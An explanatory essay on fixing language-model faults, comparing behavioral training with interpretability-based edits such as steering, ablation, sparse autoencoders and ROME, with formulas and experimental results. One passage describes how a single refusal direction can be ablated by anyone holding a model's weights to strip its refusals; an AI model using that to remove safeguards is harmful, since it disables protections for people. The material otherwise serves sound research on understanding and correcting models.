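# Interpretability-based editing and behavioral training as ways to fix AI models reliably

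## What it means to fix a trained model, and two ways to do it

A large language model is a text-generating neural network, a program whose behavior depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic train these networks on huge amounts of text, then train them further to act as assistants. Some of the resulting assistants flatter their users, and some confidently state falsehoods. To fix such a fault, a developer can train the model on better behavior, or look for the parts of the network that produce the fault and change them. The second approach draws on interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies how networks arrive at their outputs.

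This choice hardly arises in ordinary software. When a program charges the wrong tax, a programmer finds the faulty line in the source code, rewrites it, and leaves a record that colleagues can read. A language model has no line of code that states its behavior. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei notes that a video-game character speaks a line of dialogue because a human wrote it into the program. Nobody can explain a language model's choice of one word over another as precisely. Amodei credits the company's co-founder Chris Olah with the remark that such systems are grown more than they are built. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) likewise says that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

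### What there is to change

A model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward block, which transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither block overwrites the vector it receives. Each adds its own output to it, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods that change models, write the process as two additions. If x is the residual stream entering a layer, m its state halfway through and x′ its state on leaving, then, leaving out some rescaling steps,

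m = x + Attention(x)

x′ = m + FeedForward(m)

Most editing methods rely on this structure. Because the last vector is a sum of contributions from every earlier block, a researcher can remove one contribution or add another and see how the output changes.

A model contains two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. Activations are the lists of numbers, or vectors, that each layer computes for a given input, so they vary with the text. A developer can change the weights once, or leave them alone and alter the activations each time the model runs. Researchers hope to find features in the activations. A feature is a property of the input or of the model's state that the network represents, often as a direction in the space of possible activations. The more strongly the property is present, the further the activation vector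 extends in that direction.

### Behavioral training

Behavioral training changes a model by training it further on examples, preferences or rewards that concern only its outputs. It uses gradient descent: the training software computes whether a small increase in each weight would improve a score on the training data, which the developer chooses how to define. It then adjusts all the weights slightly in the directions that improve the score, and repeats this many times.

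In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies a prompt x and a good answer y, and training raises the probability that the model gives to each token of that answer by minimizing −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁). Preference training needs only a person or another model to mark the better of two answers to the same prompt. A common version assigns each answer a score r and minimizes −log σ(r(better) − r(worse)), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. This widens the gap between the two scores. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores each one, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The grader may be a person, another model, or a program that checks whether some code runs.

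None of these signals refers to anything inside the network, and they can contain little information. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay from a company founded to apply interpretability, points out that a single reward or preference label carries far less information than an expert's comments would. In its example, a model trained on correct math solutions written in a pirate's voice gets better at math but also starts to talk like a pirate. The data reward both, and the training signal gives the developer no way to reinforce only one.

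### Interpretability-based editing

Interpretability-based editing means changing the specific weights or activations that an analysis of the network has identified as the cause of a fault. The quality of the analysis limits how well the edit can work.

Researchers often use probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict some property, such as whether a statement is false, from a model's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the model uses it. Zhang and colleagues rate probing as weak evidence about causes, partly because a probe can learn the task on its own.

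Another tool, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), addresses the fact that single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the storage of more features than the network has dimensions. An SAE is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation vector x as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary:

a = f(Ex + b)

x̂ = Da + c

Here E, D, b and c are learned, f is a simple nonlinear function, a lists how active each feature is, and x̂ is the reconstruction. Training minimizes ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖a‖₁. The first term penalizes inaccurate reconstruction, the second penalizes using many features at once, and λ sets the balance. The columns of D are the feature directions, and researchers usually use 16 to 128 times as many as the activation has dimensions. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in its model Claude 3 Sonnet, though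 Amodei thinks even a small model may hold a billion concepts or more. The reconstruction also loses a good deal of information. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from a 16-million-feature dictionary. The model then predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

Interfering with the network gives better evidence about causes. A researcher sets one component to zero, or to the value it took on a different input, and measures how much the output changes. This takes a lot of compute because each component needs its own run, and the interference can produce artifacts.

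Suppose that the analysis has yielded a direction v, and write h for the activation vector at some layer. Steering adds a fixed vector while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the push, and a negative α pushes the other way. Researchers often obtain v by running the model on prompts that bring out a behavior and on prompts that bring out its opposite, then subtracting one average activation from the other. SAE features can also supply the direction. In 2024 Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its models, and the model then brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. A push strong enough to change the behavior had side effects in nearly every conversation.

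Ablation removes something instead. To remove the part of an activation that lies along v, where v has length 1, one computes

h′ = h − (h·v)v

The product h·v measures how far h extends along v, and subtracting that multiple of v from h leaves h′·v = h·v − (h·v)(v·v) = 0. This does not change activations that have no component along v, whereas steering shifts every activation by the same amount. Sharkey and colleagues describe how Arditi and colleagues found a single direction in chat models that helps cause them to refuse harmful requests. A developer could use this knowledge to strengthen refusals, but anyone else with access to the weights could use it to remove them.

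Steering and ablation, as described so far, have to be repeated at every run. A change to a weight matrix W lasts:

W′ = W + ΔW

The simplest version uses two vectors, u and k, and sets ΔW = ukᵀ. For an input x, the matrix then returns W′x = Wx + (k·x)u, which is the old output plus a multiple of u proportional to how far x points along k. An input at right angles to k gets exactly the old output. The edit is less local in practice than in theory, because few inputs are exactly at right angles to k, and a related idea will share part of k's direction and so part of the change. Ablation can also be made permanent this way. With ΔW = −vvᵀW in every matrix that writes to the residual stream, the model can no longer write anything along v.

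### Training that an analysis guides

Editing and training overlap. Zhang and colleagues describe updates of the form θ′ = θ + M ⊙ Δθ, where θ is all the model's weights, Δθ is the change found by gradient descent, and M is a mask that lets some weights change and keeps the rest fixed. The training objective rewards the behavior the developer wants and penalizes drift from the original model on other material. The developer chooses the mask by analyzing the network. If the mask is poorly chosen, training may fail to produce the behavior or may move the fault to other components.

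This is one form of interpretability-guided training, in which developers use an analysis of the model's internals to choose the data, the reward or what the model may learn. Goodfire proposes a more selective form. In the pirate case, its researchers measure how strongly the update from each example pushes on each labelled SAE feature. The updates push on features for math and pirate talk, but also on others, such as those for encouraging language and sentences that begin with "So". A developer could then keep the math and discard the rest. Deleting the pirate direction from the update fails, because the model learns another way to express the same habit with further training. Goodfire reports better results from other methods, including reinforcement learning in which the reward comes from a probe that reads a frozen copy of the model.

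### Four tests of a fix

How far anyone can rely on a fix depends on four properties, whether the developer trains the model, edits it or does both. Generalization is how well the fix works on inputs unlike those used to make it. Locality is how well it leaves unrelated behavior unchanged. Persistence is how well it survives later training and pressure, including from users who want the old behavior back. Auditability is how well someone else can check what the fix changed and why it works. The repair to the tax program would do well on all four, or a colleague could quickly see why it didn't.

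OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless fault in which these properties did not occur together. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models used goblins and gremlins more often in their metaphors, and use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after that model's launch. OpenAI traced the habit to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". A reward meant to encourage that personality had scored answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" above answers without them in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited. The habit spread beyond the answers to which the reward applied, growing during training at nearly the same relative rate without the Nerdy instructions as with them. OpenAI later found many mentions of the creatures in the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, where they could reintroduce the habit.

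OpenAI's remedies all had gaps. Retiring the personality in March 2026 reduced mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4, but it also took away a style that some users had chosen. The next model, GPT-5.5, never had the personality and still mentioned the creatures more often. For GPT-5.5 in Codex, its coding tool, OpenAI added an instruction to the text that the model receives before the user's request. This patch is easy to read and leaves the weights untouched, so it does well on locality and on at least the first half of auditability. But it works only in the product that includes the instruction, and only while the instruction stays in place. OpenAI published a short command that removes it, for users who want the goblins back. The company also removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data. Those changes address the cause, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone had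 identified it.

### The dispute

In Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability*, Eric Ho hopes that researchers will be able to find problems as they arise, trace them to their causes and "make surgical edits to robustly fix them". Ho imagines debugging tools for networks like those programmers use for software, including a version of the code diff, which lists the lines changed between two versions of a program. Developers could then see what a round of training did even when they did not know what to look for. Ho argues that this is feasible because researchers can read every weight and activation in a network and repeat an experiment as often as their computing budget allows, whereas biologists work with imperfect measurements of living cells. Ho also points to orderly structure already found in networks, such as a genomics model whose activations reveal a species' place on the tree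 of life. This access and structure make the project reasonable, but they do not show that a particular fault has a cause small enough to cut out, and Ho grants that nobody knows how much of a model's behavior researchers will be able to explain.

Amodei shares the optimism but would use interpretability more to diagnose models than to edit them. He compares this to a doctor who gives a patient an MRI scan, prescribes a drug, and scans again to see whether it worked. Developers would use interpretability to find a tendency to deceive, treat it with existing training methods, and then check again. Amodei expected a reliable scan within five to ten years and gave Anthropic the goal of detecting most model problems by 2027. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the company's interpretability team has since turned from full understanding of networks towards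 nearer-term safety work. Amodei's plan is less demanding than Ho's because it could succeed even if every surgical edit failed, since the scan only has to show what is wrong and whether training has fixed it.

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott doubt that researchers can explain models in terms of neurons and circuits at all. They compare a model to the weather, which meteorologists do not predict by tracking molecules. An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind fills perhaps a paragraph. They argue that if such a short explanation captured the model's behavior, nobody would have needed such a large model. The explanation would leave out the long tail of unusual cases, where much of the danger lies. They also point to interpretability's poor track record. In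 one DeepMind study of a 70-billion-parameter model, researchers spent months identifying a group of components behind one task, and those components did worse when the task's format changed slightly.

The argument from size is strongest against a complete explanation, which a repair may not need; a mechanic can replace a brake without a theory of the whole car. The point about unusual cases is harder to answer, because an edit based on a partial explanation may fail in the cases the explanation doesn't cover. Some recent evidence supports both sides. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that it usually takes changes to many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but that those neurons mostly represent related concepts, so the fact is spread out but still readable. Hendrycks and Hiscott favor working on the internals through representation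 engineering, which looks for patterns across many neurons and strengthens or suppresses them. Steering along such a pattern is an edit in the sense used here. They disagree with Ho largely about the scale at which to look.

A third group sees little need for either kind of analysis, because better data, better rewards and harder testing have fixed most faults so far. Christopher Potts, an interpretability researcher at Stanford, is not part of this group, but he states its best case in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025). In 2025 an update made OpenAI's model GPT-4o flatter its users extremely. People noticed the problem from the model's behavior, and OpenAI found the causes by informal analysis and fixed them with better training and a better system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation). As far as the public knows, no one traced the flattery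 to any weight or activation. OpenAI likewise found the reward that caused the goblins by comparing outputs and scores. Potts would rely on adversarial behavioral testing to judge risk in the near term, but he would also invest in interpretability for the long term, because he expects behavioral tests to start failing as the stakes rise and situations become more adversarial.

Ho draws the opposite lesson from the GPT-4o case. Before the release, OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but the company had no tool that could identify the specific problem. The model was released with the fault, which was discovered through users' reports.

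## Theory: whether a behavior sits in parts small enough to edit

Hendrycks and Hiscott object to explanations of whole models, but a narrower objection applies to repairs. Networks represent more features than they have dimensions, so the features overlap. A behavior therefore depends on many neurons and weights, most of which also serve other behaviors, and a change strong enough to stop it will disturb the others. If a developer removes only one part, later layers make up for some of the loss, and the fault may remain. Different explanations of the network can also fit the same behavior equally well, so a developer whose edit works may still not know why. If this argument is right, small edits will be unreliable, and large ones will be no easier to check than ordinary training.

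### How overlapping features interfere

The argument starts from superposition, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) examined in *Toy Models of Superposition*. The residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 dimensions, so at most 4,096 directions in it can all be at right angles to one another. Vastly more can be nearly at right angles, so a network can store many extra features if they overlap slightly.

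The cosine of the angle between two directions measures their overlap. It is 0 at right angles and 1 when the directions coincide. Suppose that f is a model's direction for flattery and g its direction for encouragement, that both have length 1, and that their cosine f·g is 0.3. Steering adds αf to the activation vector h, and the reading along g becomes

g·(h + αf) = g·h + 0.3α

A push of 5 along flattery therefore moves encouragement by 1.5. Ablation has a milder version of the same problem. An activation of 5g contains encouragement and no flattery, but its component along f is still 1.5 because the two directions overlap. Subtracting that component leaves 5 − 1.5 × 0.3 = 4.55 along g, so ablating flattery removes 9% of the encouragement.

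Most pairs of features should overlap far less than this. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that the cosine between two random directions in d dimensions has an average of 0 and a variance of 1/d. With 4,096 dimensions, its typical size is 1/64, or about 0.016, so a push of 5 moves an unrelated feature by only about 0.08.

Small overlaps add up when many features are active together. If n features are active at strength 1, a reading along any other direction picks up n small contributions, some positive and some negative. Their variances add, so the typical total for a thousand features is

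√(n/d) = √(1000/4096) ≈ 0.49

A feature present at strength 1 will then often read as 0.5 or 1.5. A later layer that treated every reading above 0.5 as "present" would miss the feature about one time in six.

This figure depends on its assumptions. SAEs usually describe an activation with fewer than 500 features. Interference would be 0.35 with 500 features and 0.11 with 50. If a thousand overlaps all had the same sign, they would add up to nearly 16 instead of partly canceling. A trained network's features also aren't random directions. A cosine of 0.3 is 19 times the typical value for random pairs, so two features that overlap this much probably do so because they are related and training placed them close together. An edit's side effects should then fall mainly on related behavior, so a developer knows where to look for them. But related behavior is often what the developer most wants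 to keep, such as encouragement when the edit is meant to remove flattery.

A developer who knows about an overlap can work around it. Pushing along f − 0.3g instead of f leaves the reading along g unchanged and still delivers 91% of the push along f. The same correction works for more features, but each independent feature added leaves the push one fewer dimension to point in. A model 4,096 dimensions wide would run out of dimensions long before millions of features were protected. The developer therefore has to choose which features to protect, and features that nobody has identified get no protection.

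### When later layers compensate

Removing a part of a network often has less effect than the part's own contribution would suggest. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) showed this in *The Hydra Effect*, using a language model with 7 billion parameters and 1,209 prompts that each called for a fact, such as which sport an athlete plays. They disabled one layer at a time by replacing its output with the output it gave on other prompts, and measured the change in the logit (the raw score that the model converts into a probability) of the model's preferred next token.

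Because every block adds its output to the residual stream, researchers can calculate how much each one contributes directly to the preferred token's score. In most layers, disabling an attention block lowered the score by less than the block's direct contribution, even though the drop should have been larger if later layers depended on that block. A later attention block contributed more than before, and some late feed-forward blocks, which normally lower the preferred token's score, lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost score. McGrath and colleagues named the increase in later attention blocks the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that regrew severed heads.

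Suppose a component adds 2 to the logit of an unwanted answer. Removing it should divide the odds of that answer, relative to a fixed alternative, by e², or about 7.4. If later layers restore 70% of the loss, the logit falls by only 0.6, which divides the odds by about 1.8. A developer might then conclude that the component hardly mattered and look elsewhere. McGrath and colleagues warn against this mistake, since more important components are more likely to have this kind of backup.

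Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied smaller parts and a wider range of text. They disabled single attention heads, the parallel units within an attention block, and found incomplete and erratic compensation in several families of models. For the same head, later components could make up nearly all of the loss on one token and very little on the next, and sometimes the model predicted better without the head. Possibly 30% of the compensation was a side effect of the model rescaling the residual stream to a standard size before producing its output. Removing a head's output usually makes the residual stream vector shorter, so the rescaling enlarges everything that remains, including other components' contributions to predicting the same token.

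Layers also counteract each other in intact models. In five of the seven families of open models that Patrawala and colleagues studied, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had written. The cosine between neighboring layers' contributions averaged about −0.2, so if the two are equally long, the second cancels a fifth of the first. When the researchers varied the size of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion. The next layer fully canceled the contribution in some directions and reinforced it in a smaller set. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that this is why steering needs such strong pushes. The next layer may cancel most of an edit made in the wrong direction, and a developer who strengthens the edit to compensate also increases its interference with overlapping features.

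If other components compensate for a removed one on some prompts but not others, an edit that stops a behavior on the developer's test prompts may leave it in place elsewhere. Compensation also makes it harder to claim that anyone understands the edit. McGrath and colleagues ask whether the component responsible for an answer is the one that produces it in the intact network or the one that takes over after the removal, and a developer needs to know about both.

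Still, compensation was on average incomplete at every layer past the 13th of 32, so removing a part usually had some effect. A developer who finds the backup can edit that too. Ablating a direction in the weights also stops later layers from writing it back, though they might produce the same behavior through another direction. This compensation happens within a single run, while the weights stay fixed. If training continues, gradient descent can also change the weights so that the model produces the behavior without the blocked direction.

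### When several explanations fit

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether only one explanation can pass the standard tests. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to run every circuit (a subnetwork that connects inputs to output) on its own. They found 85 circuits that always gave the right answer. They could also interpret each circuit as a sequence of logical steps in 535.8 different ways on average.

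These differences would matter to someone planning an edit. XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". The first contains a step that detects when both inputs are 1, and disabling that step would turn XOR into a plain "or". The second has no such step, so a developer who believed the first account would look for a part that does not exist if the second is correct.

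Starting from the algorithm did not single out one explanation either. Méloux and colleagues took two candidate algorithms and searched for groups of neurons whose values matched each algorithm's steps. They tested the matches causally, by swapping in the neurons' values from a different input and checking whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

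It is unclear how far this carries over to language models. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logical functions at once lowered the number, at least up to four functions. A language model is far wider than these networks and also performs far more tasks with the same weights, so the two effects push the number in opposite directions. Nobody can list all the circuits in such a model to see which effect is larger.

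The 85 circuits also share parts, since six hidden neurons are too few for 85 independent mechanisms, and removing a shared part may disable many circuits. The circuit test shows only that a subnetwork can do the job alone, not that the whole network relies on it. Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic reply, that an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control the network, even if other explanations do so equally well. This will satisfy a developer who can test the edit on every kind of input that matters, but it is less useful to an auditor who wants to know what will happen on untested inputs, because rival explanations may give different predictions there.

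An explanation can seem plausible even when there is nothing to explain. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people, and a standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to predict social emotions. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue that probes, SAEs and even causal analyses can similarly yield plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Researchers should therefore test each finding against specific alternative explanations. Editing helps because an edit based on an explanation that matches nothing in the network will usually fail.

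### Evidence that the parts are more orderly

Some behaviors depend largely on a small part of the network. The best-known example is the direction Arditi and colleagues found for refusing harmful requests. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) cites a similar result by Orgad and colleagues, who found that a model's ability to produce harmful text depends on a compact set of weights that they could remove. Single neurons can also be useful for changing behavior. Each neuron in a feed-forward block adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that these vectors steer models about as well as directions obtained by training.

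The first part of Shone and Dunlap's work bears more directly on superposition. They studied what a neuron adds to the output, whereas earlier researchers had mostly studied what makes a neuron fire and had found mixtures of concepts. Shone and Dunlap checked their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving the neurons' outputs to other layers. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. These results fit their finding that facts are spread over many neurons but remain readable.

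A neuron can be easy to understand and still hard to edit without side effects, because it can serve unrelated subjects at different times. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B pushes the model towards the word "John" both when the text is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. A developer who silenced this neuron to make the model less useful for cracking passwords would also weaken its answer about the Gospel.

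In October 2026, Cammarata went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that superposition was the wrong explanation for the apparent mixtures in early models. Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher, had helped present the original evidence for superposition, which came from the image model InceptionV1. Almost no neurons in that model's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after Cammarata improved the architecture without changing the model's size or training data. Cammarata also studied the language model Qwen3-32B, treating each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate poles, and estimates that about 90% of these poles have one main function. In Cammarata's view, most of the remaining mixtures grew from a single starting point. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself".

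If few neurons matter at any moment, someone editing the model has fewer to search through. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied another Qwen model, which sends each token through only some of its feed-forward units, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, ran a similar test on 23 open models and found that the result varied with model size. Within Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed to keep the increase in error within 2.9% fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

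Repairing a fault requires understanding only the neurons behind it, and for simple tasks there may be few of them. This matters because nobody could read 286,000 neurons for every token. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as SAE features do. About a hundred neurons were enough to control whether a model made its verbs agree with their subjects. However, grammatical agreement is much narrower than flattery and easier to score.

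### Networks built to have small parts

Another reply to the sceptics is to train networks that are less tangled from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained models on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still perform it. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, dense model that predicted text equally well.

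One task was to end quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that began it. In the sparse model, one neuron detects a quotation mark, a second distinguishes single from double, and an attention head copies that information to the point where the text should end. The model could still do the task when Gao and colleagues froze everything outside this circuit at its average value, but performance fell sharply when they disabled only the circuit.

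Another circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested inside other lists. It averages a signal from opening brackets over all the preceding text, so the researchers predicted that longer lists would dilute the signal and cause errors. When tested, the model did fail on longer lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. Developers would want the explanation behind a repair to support testable predictions like this one.

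Even these circuits are connected to the rest of the network. The components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to other parts, and the circuit uses nine of them. Editing those components could affect whatever depends on the other 32.

The bigger limitation is that companies do not build their products from weight-sparse models. Gao and colleagues describe these models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and unlikely ever to match the most capable models. They also had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They have early results with "bridges", which are learned translations between the activations of a sparse model and those of an existing dense one. Gao, who argues in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* for trying to understand networks completely, expects such extensions to be feasible. For now, the small circuits are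 evidence of what training can produce, but only weak evidence of what the models in use contain.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim measured the difference between sparse and dense models for single weights. They set one weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, had a language model write a short rule describing those places, and tested the rule on new text. Such a rule describes when a weight matters, but not what it does. The rules held up reliably for 15% and 9.6% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense ones. Single weights are therefore poor units for editing dense models, although neurons or directions may still work.

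### From "distributed" to "not editable"

How many parts a behavior has depends on how one divides up the network. Sharkey and colleagues point out that networks do not split naturally into neurons or attention heads, which gives both sides an argument. A direction can have a nonzero entry in each of 4,096 dimensions, and removing it then changes nearly every number in a weight matrix. The edit is large when counted in weights, even though it removes only one direction. Another researcher can write that direction down, remove it from a second copy of the model and check the result.

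The word "distributed" also covers two different situations, which a note by Anthropic calls composition and superposition. In composition, a network might represent a red circle by combining a part for red with a part for circle. These parts need not interfere, so a developer could edit one without changing the other. In superposition, features have to share space, which causes interference. A developer therefore can't predict how much damage an edit will do from knowing only that a fact involves many neurons.

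Behavioral training slightly adjusts huge numbers of weights and often works, which shows that developers can change distributed behavior. But a weight change that affects one feature also affects the features that overlap with it, whether the change comes from training or from a manual edit. The advantage of training is that damage that shows up on the training data worsens the objective, so gradient descent corrects for it without anyone having to identify the feature. A developer editing by hand has to measure and correct that damage separately. Neither method has this protection on inputs unlike the training data.

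Editing is riskier when a behavior is spread across many neurons. Suppose that each change to a neuron has a 1% chance of damaging something unrelated, and that these risks are independent. The chance of causing some damage is then about 10% for ten changes and 63% for a hundred. A fault with hundreds of parts will therefore probably be hard to edit cleanly, but the calculation gives no reason to think that every fault has that many.

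Theory cannot provide the numbers for such a calculation. The 0.5 figure for interference assumes random directions, and the 70% figure for compensation comes from factual recall in one model. Either could be much higher or lower for a tendency to deceive. Flattery might depend mostly on one direction, or it might be hundreds of separate habits that share a name. To find out which, a developer has to make the edit and test the model on prompts not used in the analysis.

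## Experiments on editing facts in a model's weights

Researchers have run this kind of test most often on single facts, which are easy to score. For example, the question "Where is the Space Needle?" has a definite answer and can be paraphrased in many ways, and editing that answer should not change the model's answers about other landmarks. Researchers usually insert a false fact, such as that the Space Needle is in Paris, so that the new answer can't come from the model's original training.

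### From causal tracing to ROME

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) first looked for where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, recalls a fact. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on the same prompt. In the first run, the model answers normally. In the second, the researchers add random noise to the vectors for the subject's name, which usually makes the answer wrong. In the third, they keep the noise but restore one activation to its value from the first run. If the right answer becomes likely again, that activation carried information needed for the answer.

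Over 1,000 facts, the noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to about 8.5%. Restoring a single layer-15 vector at the last token of the subject's name raised that average by 8.7 percentage points. Most of this effect came through feed-forward blocks. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers retrieve facts as the model processes the end of a name, and that attention later copies the result to the position where the model predicts the answer.

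They tested this idea with Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes one matrix in one of those blocks and treats it as a memory that maps keys to values. The key k* is the vector that enters the matrix at the end of the subject's name, averaged over about 50 random openings to the sentence. The value v* is the output that would make the model give the new answer. ROME finds v* by gradient descent, with a penalty for changing how the model completes "Space Needle is a". The edit therefore still relies on some training, but of one vector rather than the weights.

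### The rank-one edit, step by step

Let the columns of K be the keys that a matrix W already handles, and the columns of V their values. Assume that W is the best least-squares fit, so it minimizes ‖WK − V‖². Then

WKKᵀ = VKᵀ

ROME looks for a matrix Ŵ that fits the old pairs as well as possible while also satisfying Ŵk* = v*. Enforcing that condition with a Lagrange multiplier, the vector Λ, gives

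ŴKKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λk*ᵀ

Now subtract the first equation from the second and write C for KKᵀ:

(Ŵ − W)C = Λk*ᵀ

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

The condition Ŵk* = v* then fixes Λ:

Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

A two-dimensional example shows what this edit does. Let W and C both be the identity matrix, so that every key returns itself, and let k* = (1, 0) and v* = (0, 1). Then Λ = (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1), and the edited matrix has rows (0, 0) and (1, 1). The key (1, 0) now returns (0, 1), while the key (0, 1), which is at right angles to k*, still returns itself. But the key (0.8, 0.6) now returns (0, 1.4). Its output changes by 80% as much as the output for k* because its cosine with k* is 0.8.

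The formula gives the same 80% whether the key (0.8, 0.6) stands for the same name in a different sentence or for another tower in Seattle. In the first case the edit has generalized, which is good, and in the second it has leaked, which is bad.

ROME uses the matrix C, which Meng and colleagues estimated from Wikipedia text, to shift leakage from keys that are common in that text to rarer ones, where it should do less harm. Suppose that k* = (0.8, 0.6) and that keys in ordinary text use the first dimension much more, so that C is diagonal with entries 4 and 1. If C were the identity matrix, the common key (1, 0) would receive 80% of the change and the rare key (0, 1) would receive 60%. With this C, the common key receives 38% and the rare key 115%.

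To measure leakage, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements with paraphrases and questions about neighboring subjects. The table gives their results for GPT-2 XL. The first two columns of figures show how often the model rated the new answer more likely than the old one. The last column shows how often it still preferred the right answer for a neighboring subject.

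| Method | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Neighbors intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

On the larger GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, fine-tuning left 10.3% of neighbors intact, while ROME left 78.9% intact. After ROME edited GPT-2 XL to describe the physicist Pierre Curie as a medical researcher, the model generated text saying he invented the first vaccine, but it still gave Robert Millikan's field as physics. These results made editing look clearly better than training, and for several years researchers treated fine-tuning as the weak baseline.

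ROME edits one fact at a time. The same group introduced MEMIT in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) to handle about 100 times as many edits as other methods could. MEMIT spreads the change over several layers. If K* and M hold the new keys and their target values for one layer, its update, as given in *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024), is

ΔW = (M − WK*)K*ᵀ(C + K*K*ᵀ)⁻¹

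This drops the strict condition and weighs the new facts against the old ones. In the two-dimensional example, the key (1, 0) would move only halfway, to (0.5, 0.5).

### Whether tracing shows where to edit

ROME's success seemed to confirm that causal tracing had found where the model stores its facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* They traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew, then used ROME to edit each fact at each of nine layers. If tracing shows where to edit, edits to a fact should work best in the layers where tracing located it.

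The tracing result was a poor predictor of an edit's success. At layer 6, ROME's usual target in this model, the correlation between the two was slightly negative, at −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The layer ROME edited explained 94.7% of the variation in success by itself, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%. Edits with ROME and MEMIT worked even though many facts appeared to be stored outside the layers these methods edit.

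ROME's average score was above 96% in every layer except the last, which may have left little variation in success to predict. But Hase and colleagues found the same pattern when they scored paraphrases and neighbors, and when they used a second dataset, a second model and another way of locating facts. They also tried other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these tasks and four editing methods, two of them forms of fine-tuning, tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variation. The models were small and the facts simple, so larger models could behave differently.

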